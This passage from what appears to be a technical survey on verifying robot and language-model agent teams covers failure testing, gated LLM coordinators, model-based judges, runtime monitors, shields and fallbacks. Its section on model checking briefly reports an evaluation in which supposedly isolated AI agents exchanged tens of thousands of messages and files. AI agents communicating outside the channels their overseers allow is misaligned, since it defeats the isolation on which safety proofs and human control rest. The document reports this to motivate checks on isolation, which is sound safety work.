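| A speaker that can't move directs a listener to a landmark (trained separately) | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) | 2,691 of 25,000 (10.8%) | 1,008 of 4,444 (22.7%) |
| Three agents spread out to cover three landmarks (one shared network) | 1,250 of 25,000 (5.0%) | 5,166 of 24,987 (20.7%) | 215 of 3,648 (5.9%) |
| A knight and a wizard fight zombies (trained separately) | 1,481 of 25,000 (5.9%) | 1,589 of 25,000 (6.4%) | 433 of 7,875 (5.5%) |

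For the speaker and listener, DisQ found almost as many failures as random testing did, in less than a fifth as many episodes. For the three agents with a shared network, DisQ made the genetic search much worse. It made little difference for the knight and the wizard. Their starting positions accounted for only 0.4 percent of the variation in reward, so no method of choosing those positions could have helped much.

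A "failure" here is an episode whose reward falls in roughly the lowest 5 percent of random episodes. Random testing therefore finds failures in about 5 percent of episodes by definition, and none of these percentages measures how dangerous a team is. A low reward also doesn't prove that coordination was at fault, since one agent may have acted badly. The premise of DisQ is weakest for mixed teams, whose members observe different things and so may have good reason to expect different rewards.

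Gross and colleagues' significance test for failures probably overstates the certainty of the differences, because it treats every episode as independent even though the genetic algorithm derives new positions from earlier ones. For rewards, they acknowledge that values within a repetition aren't independent, and they compare averages by repetition.

DisQ also needs access to every agent's reward estimates. It suits developers testing their own teams, but it couldn't test a partner agent whose supplier reveals only the agent's actions.

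### The gap between simulator and world

Chambers and colleagues measured part of this gap by trying to reproduce six of the confirmed faults outdoors, on a six-rotor drone running the same software as in the simulator.

| Fault in simulation | Result in the field |
|---|---|
| A command to land while hovering has no effect | Recurred: the drone began to land, then flew to its next waypoint |
| The pilot can't take manual control during take-off | Recurred |
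| The drone switches rapidly between flight modes while landing | Recurred: the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash |
| A command to return during take-off has no effect | Recurred |
| The pilot gets control only after landing if the drone has crossed a virtual boundary | Did not recur |
| The pilot can't take control after a boundary warning | Did not recur |

Four of the six faults recurred. With so few faults, a 95 percent confidence interval for the proportion of simulated faults that are real runs from about 22 to 96 percent. The two faults that did not recur are more informative than the proportion, because both involved the virtual boundary. The researchers concluded that the simulator represented the boundary poorly, so engineers should place less trust in other simulation results that depend on it, including successful ones.

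The experiment started from faults found in simulation, so it couldn't show how many real faults the simulator misses. The debris-removal arm had one such fault. It met its requirements in simulation, but its gripper couldn't always reach the required force. To look for missed faults, engineers also need to repeat in the real world scenarios that passed in simulation. If the rescue team's simulator delivers every radio message instantly, even a million runs won't reveal that the ground robot leaves the pad too late when a warning is delayed.

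Simulators can't reproduce some scenarios. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes software that uses language models to write test scenarios for drones. One scenario, a river rescue, included the movements of a drowning person, which the available drone simulators couldn't simulate.

### What developers do in practice

There is little systematic evidence about how developers test autonomous systems. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 110 people who had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering. The answers date from April to June 2019, and only 32 to 37 people answered the questions about verification.

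Of 32 respondents, 56 percent said they had specifically verified the autonomous functions, 22 percent said they hadn't, and the rest chose "not applicable". The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their contacts, mailing lists, conferences and online forums. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who had verified the functions could be anywhere from about 40 to 70 percent.

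The most common methods were simulation-based testing (20 percent), unit and integration testing (19 percent), and manual reviews (18 percent). Automated analysis of models was the least common, at 3 percent. The paper reports these as percentages of respondents, but people could select several methods, so they may be percentages of all selections. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the figures.

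Of 36 respondents, 83 percent had checked performance and 78 percent correctness, but only 56 percent had checked safety and 11 percent security. The safety figure is lower than might be expected, since 45 percent of the 97 respondents to an earlier question said that a failure of their system could be hazardous or catastrophic.

Machine learning made up only 12 percent of the methods in the autonomous components that respondents described, so the survey is a poor guide to how developers test teams that use machine learning today. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

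## Assessing teams of language-model agents

The rescue team's coordinator has eight states, and a model checker can explore all of them. Suppose the rescue service replaces this coordinator with a language model that can act on reports such as "north wall down, someone shouting behind the school". No state machine could use such a report, but nobody can list all the language model's choices, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 pieces (all numbers for the rescue team are illustrative). The model may also give different responses to the same input.

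Much of the earlier verification still applies if engineers surround the model with ordinary software. The model proposes a command, and a program called a gate decides whether the command takes effect.

| Earlier step | With a language-model coordinator |
|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Survive. The gate accepts only 13 commands: send the drone to one of six sectors, send the ground robot to one of six sectors, or wait |
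| Message formats | Survive. Every command has fixed fields, and the gate rejects anything it can't read |
| Task state | Survives if a program records which sectors the team has photographed and searched. The model could misremember a record kept only in its conversation |
| Complete model of the coordinator's choices | Lost. A verifier can assume only that the model may propose anything at any time |
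| Deadline for assigning a sector | Needs a new guarantee, since the model may never propose an acceptable command |

The gate can check whether the drone has photographed sector 4, but not whether sector 4 is the best place to send the robot. The engineers should therefore give the model as few safety-critical jobs as possible. For example, the coordinator must pass every reported position to the ground robot. A program can copy each position from one message to the other, so that the model cannot leave it out.

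### Five mismatches with classical testing

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal through a series of actions. They identify five assumptions of simple component testing that don't fit such systems:

- Determinacy. A test that passes once should pass again. The new coordinator may choose sector 3 today and sector 5 tomorrow after the same report, so testers must decide which range of choices is acceptable.
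- Decomposition. Tests of the parts, together with some integration tests, should support a claim about the whole. In agentic systems, failures often come from the way the model, its memory, its tools and other agents work together.
- Specification. Requirements should be exact statements about inputs and outputs. "Ask the operator when in doubt" is not.
- Environment. Testers should be able to reproduce the operating conditions. The coordinator depends on outside services, changing data and people's replies.
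- Time. A system that was correct at release should stay correct. The coordinator's memory grows during use, and its supplier may update the model.

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that several of these problems are older than language models. The deadlock over the landing pad, for instance, was a decomposition failure in a team with written rules. They regard three features as new or much worse in agentic systems: an open-ended set of actions, interfaces in ordinary language whose meaning can change unnoticed, and memory that makes behaviour depend on history. Engineers can still use classical methods for narrower tasks, such as testing the gate like any other program, injecting faults into messages and tool replies, and controlling changes of model version. None of these methods alone is enough to support a claim about a whole run from results about its parts.

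Of the 262 papers in the review, 105 mainly concern behaviour, 61 safety, 47 interaction between agents, 35 regulation, and only 14 whether evidence stays valid over time. Of the 47 papers on interaction, 36 contributed benchmarks and none contributed an assurance case.

These counts measure how many papers were published, not how good the methods are. A single reviewer selected the papers from 4,767 records, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected ones, so the review may have missed relevant work. A second reviewer independently classified the 262 selected papers and agreed on the main topic of 226. That reviewer put only ten in the category of validity over time, so the shortage doesn't depend on one person's classification. The shortage partly reflects the recent surge in papers that evaluate language-model agents. Validity over time was the main topic of seven of the 53 papers published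 before 2025, and of seven of the 209 published since.

### How language-model teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present the best-known classification of failures, MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It has 14 types of failure in three classes. They developed it from 150 traces, which are complete logs of what the agents wrote and did. Human experts labelled the failures and reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the full collection of more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks.

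| Class | Share of failures | What it could look like in the rescue team |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | The coordinator repeats a finished step or doesn't recognise that the mission is over |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | A report mentions "the school", the district has two, and the coordinator doesn't ask which |
| Task verification | 23.5% | An agent approves a search plan that omits sector 6 |

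These are shares of the recorded failures, so they don't measure how often a team fails. They also come from software agents working on benchmark tasks and may differ for robots.

A common error isn't necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, steps were repeated in more than half of the runs in each group, so some repetition may be a normal part of exploring. Incorrect verification occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones, which makes it a much better warning sign.

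Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, made a similar comparison for debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. From these they compared 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer against 500 that ended with a right one.

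| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong view of the problem that persists | 8% | 60% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

At least one error occurred in 91.2 percent of the successful debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends more on correcting mistakes than on avoiding them. This is plausible, but the last row is weak evidence for it, because a debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. The labelling may also have widened the gap, because the labels for failed debates were based on summaries of what had gone wrong, whereas the model that labelled the successful debates wasn't given the outcome.

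Their comparisons of team designs are more useful to an engineer. Giving the agents a way to look up evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. For the rescue team, this suggests giving a language-model coordinator access to the drone's pictures before adding more language models to discuss them.

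No general list of failures will fit every team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures of agents that forecast events. One, in which the agents' estimates drifted to a midpoint, didn't clearly fit any category in MAST. A list of past failures also doesn't show which failures a new design will have, so engineers still need to analyse the hazards of their own team of agents.

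### Evaluating whole runs, more than once

A team can perform badly and still get a good final result. Suppose the coordinator sends the drone to sector 2 three times, but the team still photographs the other sectors just in time because there is no wind. A test that records only whether the team met the deadline would count this run as a success.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 traces and found habits that an overall score doesn't reveal, such as guessing a database's structure without checking it, or replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative. A coordinator that makes such replacements might receive a call from Mill Lane, fail to find the street on the map and send the robot to Hill Lane.

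Testers can instead evaluate the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions along with a record of where each piece of information came from. A program can check this log against many rules, for example that the coordinator never orders the robot into a sector without a photograph. An order that breaks this rule counts as a violation even if the coordinator withdraws it a second later. These checks matter because failed runs often end without an error message, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of language-model agents.

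Each scenario also needs several runs. Suppose testers run 20 scenarios once each, and the team succeeds in 18. It may always succeed in those 18 and always fail in the other two, in which case the engineers should study those two. Or it may succeed nine times out of ten in every scenario, in which case the two failures were bad luck and the problem could appear anywhere. Running each scenario 20 times would usually distinguish the two cases. (The repeats don't count as 20 new scenarios when testers calculate a statistical bound.)

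### Checks written as ordinary code

A program can catch some simple failures, such as formatting mistakes. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the errors of AgentVerse, a framework in which a language model first recruits a team by listing its members in a fixed format. With one 14-billion-parameter model, formatting mistakes caused 53 percent of the errors on one benchmark and 57 percent on another. This was an unusually bad case, but it shows that a format check can catch a large share of errors.

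In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tested a larger set of checks. They started from ReAct, a common type of agent that alternates between reasoning in words, using a tool and reading the result until it decides that it has finished. Nothing outside this loop can reject its answer. Afoud and Wu added up to seven checks on each answer, such as whether it is empty and whether it names a person or organisation when the question begins with "who". If an answer fails, the agent can try again a limited number of times. If every attempt fails, it gives no answer and reports which check failed.

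The pilot comprised 47 runs of five configurations on five questions, each requiring four linked facts. All the agents used the same small model, with 8 billion parameters. The plain agent answered nothing in ten runs, while the agent with checks answered correctly in eight out of ten. Three details weaken this result:

- The second run of each question with the checked agent exactly repeated the first, because the model always chose its most likely output. The evidence is therefore four questions out of five.
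- The checked agent also had a rule against repeating an identical action. The plain agent's main problem was calling the same tool endlessly, so this rule alone might explain the improvement.
- Every answer that any agent gave was correct, so the pilot couldn't test whether the checks catch confident mistakes. In informal trials with larger models, some plausible but unsupported answers passed all of them.

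The pilot also shows why checking each step separately isn't enough. When Afoud and Wu added a planning stage that divided each question into steps, the number of correct runs fell from eight to one. In one run, the second step returned a person's name, but the third step needed a region. Every result passed its check, but no check compared the steps.

In a team, engineers can also check messages before they reach another agent. Agent2Agent, a widely used standard, specifies how agents find each other and delegate tasks, but it doesn't check whether their agreements make sense. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a program between the agents. The program returns a message to its sender if a required field is missing or the message breaks a rule, such as revealing a bid before an auction closes. If a message is only suspicious, the program delivers it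 with a warning.

In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. The agents preferred different goods, and each valued its preferred good twice as highly as the other good, so an even split achieved only 75 percent of the best possible total value. Each row covers 30 negotiations. The last two columns describe successful negotiations only.

| Model and condition | Reached agreement | Average share of best value | Standard deviation |
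|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Smaller model, fixed message types | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Smaller model, fixed types and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Larger model, free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Larger model, fixed message types | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Larger model, fixed types and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

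Fixed message types alone brought agreement to 100 percent, so the checks couldn't raise it further. The checks did make the smaller model's results more consistent. For the larger model, the change in spread is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers' scoring program was a source of error. It first put the smaller model's success rate in free conversation at 70 percent. After a correction and a new set of runs, the figure was 90 percent. Two of the three remaining failures, when read by hand, proved to be real agreements in a form the program didn't recognise.

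A second experiment used an auction whose rules make it best for each bidder to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. With both models, the item always went to the right bidder. The winning bid exactly matched the item's value to the winner in all 30 auctions with the larger model, but in only one of 30 with the smaller. Checking only who won would have missed this difference. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to share five jobs, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded. The preprint still contains drafting notes, and all its models came through one provider, so other researchers should replicate the results before anyone relies on them.

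### Model checking the workflow around the model

A verifier can model the software around a language model and assume that the language model might propose anything, since it can't model the language model's choices. Verifiers handled unpredictable sensor reports the same way for agents with explicit beliefs.

Suppose the gate sends the drone only to unphotographed sectors, and the ground robot only to sectors that have been photographed but not searched. Each of the six sectors is unphotographed, photographed or searched, so the mission record has $3^6 = 729$ states. At every decision, the model checker tries all 13 commands and an unreadable reply. It can then prove that, if the record is accurate, the coordinator never sends the robot into an unphotographed sector. The proof doesn't depend on which language model the team uses, so it remains valid when the supplier updates the model.

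The liveness property fails at first, with a counterexample in which the language model outputs "wait" forever. The engineers can add a fallback rule that applies when the drone is available and a sector still needs photographing. The rule allows the model three attempts to assign a sector, each lasting at most three seconds. If all three fail, a program assigns the nearest suitable sector. As long as the program takes less than a second, the drone receives an assignment within the required ten seconds whatever the model does.

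To count failed attempts, the workflow needs a variable with three values, which gives 729 × 3 = 2,187 states. Combined with the drone's 132 states and the ground robot's 24, this gives up to 6.9 million joint states, which is still few enough to check. The low-battery warning should go directly from the drone to the robot, so that access to the pad doesn't depend on the language model either.

These guarantees would also hold for a coordinator that proposed commands at random. The service has a reason to use the language model only if it finds survivors sooner than the fallback rule does on its own, so tests must check whether it does.

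The proof also assumes that the model can reach the vehicles only through the gate and, in a team with several language models, that the models have no other way to communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The verifier therefore has to check on the real system that the agents are isolated.

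### Using one model to judge another

Ordinary code can't determine whether the coordinator has understood a report correctly. Many developers use a second language model to judge such questions. This is cheaper than human review, but the judge is also unverified and makes its own errors.

The judges in the VReAct pilot were the same model as the agent, and they contributed little. One rejected all five plans it received for not guaranteeing facts that only a search could reveal. The judges' only successful correction was to a placeholder answer, and Afoud and Wu later wrote three lines of code that catch the same mistake. They argue that a judge built on the agent's own model shares the agent's blind spots, but they didn't measure this. Pitre and colleagues found that failed debates between copies of one model involved more failures to recover and fewer communication failures than failed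 debates between different models. Shared blind spots could explain this, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

Shared errors can make a judge much less useful than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose the coordinator misunderstands 5 percent of reports, and the judge misses 20 percent of ordinary misunderstandings. If the two models' errors are independent, 1 percent of reports lead to an undetected mistake. Now suppose half of the coordinator's misunderstandings come from local expressions that the judge also misreads. The judge misses all of these (2.5 percent of reports) and 20 percent of the rest (another 0.5 percent), so the rate of undetected mistakes rises to 3 percent.

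Using several different judges helps only if their errors differ, and their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which describes a way to derive a separate list of failures for each system, points out that agreement between language models can't establish that their labels match human judgement. The method uses no human labels, so its developers tested it separately against experts' labels from the TRAIL benchmark. Judges can also disagree, as in *MAESTRO*, where three further judge models received the same final answers along with the correct ones but sometimes blamed different causes for the same failure.

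Engineers should therefore test a judge on real coordinator mistakes that people have identified, because invented ones may be easier to spot. They should measure the proportion of these mistakes that the judge misses, since overall accuracy can be misleading. If 5 percent of the coordinator's decisions are wrong, a judge that approves everything is right 95 percent of the time. If a judge catches all of 60 independent mistakes, the calculation for failure-free test runs puts its miss rate below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Engineers must repeat the test when either model changes.

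They can also limit the damage a bad judge does by letting it reject commands that the gate has accepted but not approve ones that the gate has refused. If each rejection counts as one of the coordinator's three attempts, and the judge must reply within the same three seconds, even a judge that rejects everything can't delay the drone's next assignment beyond ten seconds.

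## Monitoring the team and re-verifying it after changes

The guarantees for the rescue team depend on assumptions about the wind, the radio and the other members, and any of these assumptions can prove false during a mission. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system's observed behaviour against a specification. Its verdicts cover only the run in progress, but it needs no model of a neural network or of supplier software that can't be inspected.

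### From a formula to a monitor

Linear temporal logic describes endless runs, whereas a monitor has only the beginning of one. Monitors therefore usually return one of three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) applies this approach to teams of agents.

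Engineers can generate such a monitor automatically. The standard construction, which *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) recalls, turns the formula into a finite-state machine:

1. Translate the formula and its negation into two automata.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can't accept any continuation.
3. Run both automata on the events as they arrive. If the formula's automaton has only marked states left, output "false". If the negation's automaton has only marked states left, output "true". Otherwise output "undecided".

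The table shows three monitors running on a short trace in which a faulty ground robot ignores the drone's warning. The drone's state is (distance, battery), and all numbers for the rescue team are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | The robot stays out of sector 4 until the drone has photographed it | The pad is free within 3 steps of each warning | The pad is eventually free after each warning |
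|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drone searches sector 4, (3,6) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1 | Drone photographs sector 4, (3,5) | True | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | Drone turns back and sends a warning, (3,4); robot is on the pad | True | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 | (2,3); robot is on the pad | True | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | (1,2); robot is on the pad | True | Undecided | Undecided |
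| 5 | Drone hovers over the pad, (0,1); robot is on the pad | True | False | Undecided |

Once a monitor has returned "true" or "false", its verdict never changes. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) therefore uses the term "trap states" for the corresponding states of the machine.

A monitor can also work by formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step. After the warning, the limit in "free within 3 steps" drops to 2, then 1, then 0, and the formula becomes false at step 5. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) uses a proof assistant to prove that this technique gives correct verdicts.

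The monitor in the last column can only return "undecided". However long the robot has stood on the pad, it might leave at the next step and then ignore a later warning. For the simpler claim "the drone eventually docks", a monitor can return "true" but never "false". *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives another example that no runtime monitor can check, the requirement that a drone arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

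Adding a deadline solves the problem, because a monitor can detect a missed deadline in a finite trace. The deadline should come from the design. Here the warning takes one step to arrive and the robot may take two more to leave, so the limit should be three steps. A limit of two would cause false alarms, and a limit of four would delay real ones.

### Switching to a fallback in time

In the trace, the alarm comes when the drone has one unit of battery left. If the nearest other flat place is two steps away, the alarm is correct but too late. Turning back with 5 units would leave the drone two units at that moment, which is enough in still air. Turning back with 6 would also cover one step wasted by the wind. (The debris-removal arm's monitors read log files after each run, so they could reveal a failure but not prevent it.)

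The Simplex design pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple, verified controller. A small program checks the state at regular intervals and hands control to the simple controller when necessary. *SEAMLiS* (2026) uses a similar switch in each robot on a team of explorers. A robot normally turns to look at unknown space, but if this becomes unsafe, it switches to a conservative policy that keeps it facing its direction of travel.

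A shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces the unsafe ones, but it does not take over from the controller.

Both designs must keep the system within $R$, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. A Simplex switch must hand control to the fallback if the state could leave $R$ before the next check. A shield may accept an action only if every state that could follow it is in $R$.

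Suppose the drone's fallback is to fly straight home and the wind may still waste one step. As with the synthesised controller, $R$ then contains the states where the battery level is at least the distance plus one. If a learned controller at (2,4) proposes flying outwards, the shield rejects the move because it would lead to (3,3), which is outside $R$. The shield would accept another step of searching at distance 2, because that leads to (2,3), which is in $R$.

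*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting mines, where satellite positioning doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands, so it must keep enough battery to fly the whole distance again.

How well a shield works depends on the quality of its information about the world. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield on a robot controlled by a network that turns pictures and instructions into movements. The shield made the robot much safer but did not prevent every collision. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.62 to 27.27 percent, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 29.35 to 50.43 percent.

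### When two fallbacks need the same pad

If the radio fails, the drone's fallback is to fly to the pad and land. The ground robot's is to drive to the pad and shut down there, where the crew can collect it. Verifiers have checked each fallback on its own.

| Step | Drone (distance, battery) | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,4), flies home | One step from the pad, drives home |
| 1 | (1,3) | On the pad, shuts down |
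| 2 | (0,2), hovers | On the pad |
| 3 | (0,1), hovers | On the pad |
| 4 | (0,0), in the air with an empty battery | On the pad |

The verifiers should have run both fallbacks together from every state in which the switch might occur. They can fix the design by having the ground robot park beside the pad, after driving off it if necessary.

The robot also needs time to detect that the radio has failed. If it expects a message at every step and reacts after $m$ missing messages, it clears the pad $m + 2$ steps after the failure. If the radio fails just as the drone turns back, the warning never arrives, so the drone must turn back with at least $m + 2$ units. If the drone turns back with 4 units, the robot can wait for at most two missing messages.

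Shields can conflict in the same way. A central shield for the pad could allow either vehicle to enter while the other waits. If engineers list each vehicle's permitted actions separately, both lists contain "enter", and both vehicles may enter at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that identified this loss of coordination and repaired it by reasoning about the members in a fixed order. The paper's own method searches for sets of local obligations that together imply the team's safety requirement, and learning then chooses among these sets.

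Checking every pair of members can still miss a conflict among three. Suppose three robots are in a narrow passage and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Each can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. The middle robot is at rest, and the other two approach it from opposite sides, each 3 metres away and moving at 2.2 metres per second.

- An outer robot and the middle one have 2 metres to spare. If the middle robot also moves away, they need only 1.21 metres.
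- The two outer robots are 6 metres apart, so they have 5 metres to spare and need 4.84.
- With the middle robot between them, the outer robots must stay 2 metres apart, which leaves only 4 metres to spare. They still need 4.84, so one of them must come too close.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such states exist for a common type of pairwise safety rule, even when robots can move in two dimensions. In its simulations of a warehouse where people ignored the robots, every episode contained a violation without a filter, and 20 to 70 percent did with the paper's pairwise filter, depending on the scenario. Every violation with the filter followed a conflict between rules that a robot could have satisfied one at a time.

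### A filter for up to thirty robots

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, built a filter that checks fallbacks jointly. Their robots steer and brake in five different ways. For example, some can turn on the spot, while others steer like cars and can't reverse. Each robot's fallback is to brake to a stop within its own limits. At every update, the filter works as follows:

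1. Each robot proposes an action.
2. For every pair of robots with less than 3 metres between them, the filter predicts where the proposed actions would take them. From there, it simulates both robots braking until they stop.
3. If any pair would come too close, the filter mixes the proposed actions with braking. All robots connected through nearby pairs use the same mixture, and the filter chooses the largest share of the proposed actions that passes the check. If no share passes, all of them brake.

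Kim and colleagues prove that this keeps the robots apart at every update, provided each pair can still brake safely when the filter starts checking it. They ran 50 simulated trials for each team size in an open area. A violation means two robots came closer than the required separation, which includes a margin.

| Method | Trials with a violation, 10 robots | 20 robots | 30 robots | Robots that arrived safely, 30 robots |
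|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Same filter, one braking model for all robots | 2% | 12% | 28% | 74.9% |
| Collision-avoidance controller without the filter | 2% | 52% | 86% | 79.5% |

The middle row matters most for a mixed team, because it shows the downside of treating different robots as if they braked alike. For 30 robots, 50 trials without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so the proof is stronger evidence than the trials. However, the proof doesn't cover the time between updates, when two robots approaching each other at their top speed of 1 metre per second can get 10 centimetres closer.

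When each robot chose its own mixture, some combinations failed the joint check in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots and 26 of 50 with 30. These failures removed the guarantee, though they didn't necessarily lead to collisions. The shared mixture avoided them but required more braking. With 30 robots, it applied full braking in 8.6 percent of the relevant control steps, compared with 0.7 percent for independent choices.

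Kim and colleagues also tested the braking check as a monitor on runs without the filter. A version that checked only distances warned of 67 to 77 percent of violations, typically 0.10 to 0.15 seconds in advance. Adding the robots' closing speed raised the share to at least 97.8 percent and the typical warning to 0.85 seconds. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs half a second to stop, so only the longer warning gives it enough time. The comparison doesn't include false alarms.

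In a laboratory, five real robots set up to move in the five different ways crossed a shared central area at up to 0.3 metres per second. All five reached their goals without a collision when the filter was on, but two collided when it was off. The filter kept the recorded safety margin of one pair from falling below zero, as it would have under the proposed actions. This shows that the check can run on real hardware, though one crossing is little evidence of how often it would fail.

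The method would not transfer directly to the rescue drone, because stopping in mid-air uses up its battery. The drone's fallback has to end on the ground, so the joint check must include the landing pad.

### Monitors that see only part of the team

Neither vehicle can check the rule "at most one vehicle stands on the pad" alone, because each measures only its own position. The team can send all its data to one monitor, which then depends on the radio, or give each member a monitor and let the monitors exchange data. In either case, engineers have to deal with missing information:

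- **Partial views.** *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for events that a monitor can't observe. One of them means that the answer is unknown and the monitor will never be able to detect a violation. A monitor on the ground robot would return this verdict for the pad rule if it had no data about the drone.
- **Late and lost messages.** Suppose the monitor learns that the robot has entered sector 4 before the drone's delayed report of the photograph arrives. A simple monitor would return "false" and stay there. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) bases verdicts on the monitor's partial knowledge, so the verdict can stay "undecided" until the gap is filled.
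- **Clock differences.** The robot's log records that it left the pad at 12:00:05.0, and the drone's log records a landing at 12:00:05.3. If the clocks may differ by half a second, the drone may have landed 0.2 seconds before the robot left. The 2019 method for decentralised monitoring assumes a shared clock. Without one, the drone can wait for a "pad clear" message before landing, which fixes the order of events whatever the clocks show.

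Engineers must also decide which team members may stop others. A ground robot can safely stop in an empty street, but if it stops on the landing pad, the drone may have nowhere to land. A reasonable rule is that any member may start its own fallback, but may ask another member only for actions that the joint check has covered, such as clearing the pad. A human operator's stop button should likewise command the drone to land.

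False alarms become more frequent as monitors are added. If three monitors each raise a false alarm in 1 percent of missions, independently, and any of them can end the mission, about 3 percent of missions will end needlessly. Requiring two monitors to agree reduces this to about 0.03 percent. But if only one monitor can detect a particular danger, the vote will suppress a true alarm, so voting makes sense only among monitors that observe the same thing.

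### What to check again after a change

When a member joins, a network is retrained or a role changes, repeating the whole verification is safe but expensive. Engineers can do less if they have recorded which assumptions, models and software versions each result used:

1. Describe the change in terms of what each member now assumes and guarantees.
2. Find every proof, test, monitor and fallback that relied on something that has changed.
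3. Check those again. If a guarantee has become weaker, find the results that assumed it and check them too.
4. Keep the results whose assumptions and models haven't changed.

The search can stop at a member whose new contract refines its old one. Here is what the procedure might give for the rescue team:

| Change | Check again | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A second drone joins | Access to the pad, the time budget, the joint fallbacks, tests of the whole team | The first drone's battery proof, with its assumption of a free pad; results about the detector alone |
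| Engineers retrain the detector | Its miss rate, robustness proofs, any closed-loop result that used its error rates, tests of the whole team | The battery proof, the pad contracts, and proofs about the ground robot's plans that allowed either output of the detector |
| The ground robot also becomes a radio relay | Its deadline for leaving the pad, its fallback, the coordinator's assignments, tests of the whole team | The drone's battery proof and results about the detector alone |

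A new team member may resemble a familiar type but not be a safe substitute for it. Wu and colleagues give a condition for when a new class of robot can reuse its parent class's braking figure. In their model, the new class must accelerate and brake at least as strongly as the parent. A light drone met this condition, but a heavy drone didn't and needed its own braking figure, though it still had to obey every distance rule for drones.

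In 91 simulated encounters, a person walked straight at the heavy drone. When the heavy drone used the ordinary drone's braking figure and a setting that made it brake late, it came too close in 48 percent of encounters, but it never did with its own figure. At the cautious setting used in the main experiments, the wrong figure caused no violations in these encounters, so tests at that setting could have missed the error.

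### Changes that preserve a proof

Some changes need no new check. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) studied agents that use finite-state machines as plans and change these plans while working. Each transition's condition specifies which actions of the agent and its teammates trigger it.

Deleting a transition or narrowing its condition can only remove possible runs, so a property that every run satisfied before still holds for every remaining run. This is true for any property in linear temporal logic, including when several agents change their plans separately. Adding a transition or widening its condition can create new runs, so it requires a new check.

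Deleting transitions can cause problems in practice. Gordon requires a changed plan to specify what happens for every possible action of the other agents, and warns that a plan with no runs left is useless. If engineers delete the ground robot's only transition off the pad, the real robot will probably stand still, which may be new behaviour.

Replacing a move with "stay in the current state" is safe in a more limited way. In a single plan, it can't make a new state reachable, so it preserves every property of the form "this never happens", but it may break a property such as "every warning leads to a departure". In a team with separate plans, it can also break the "never" properties. For example, a robot that stays on the pad enters no new state of its own, but the joint state "robot on the pad, drone above it with an empty battery" may become reachable.

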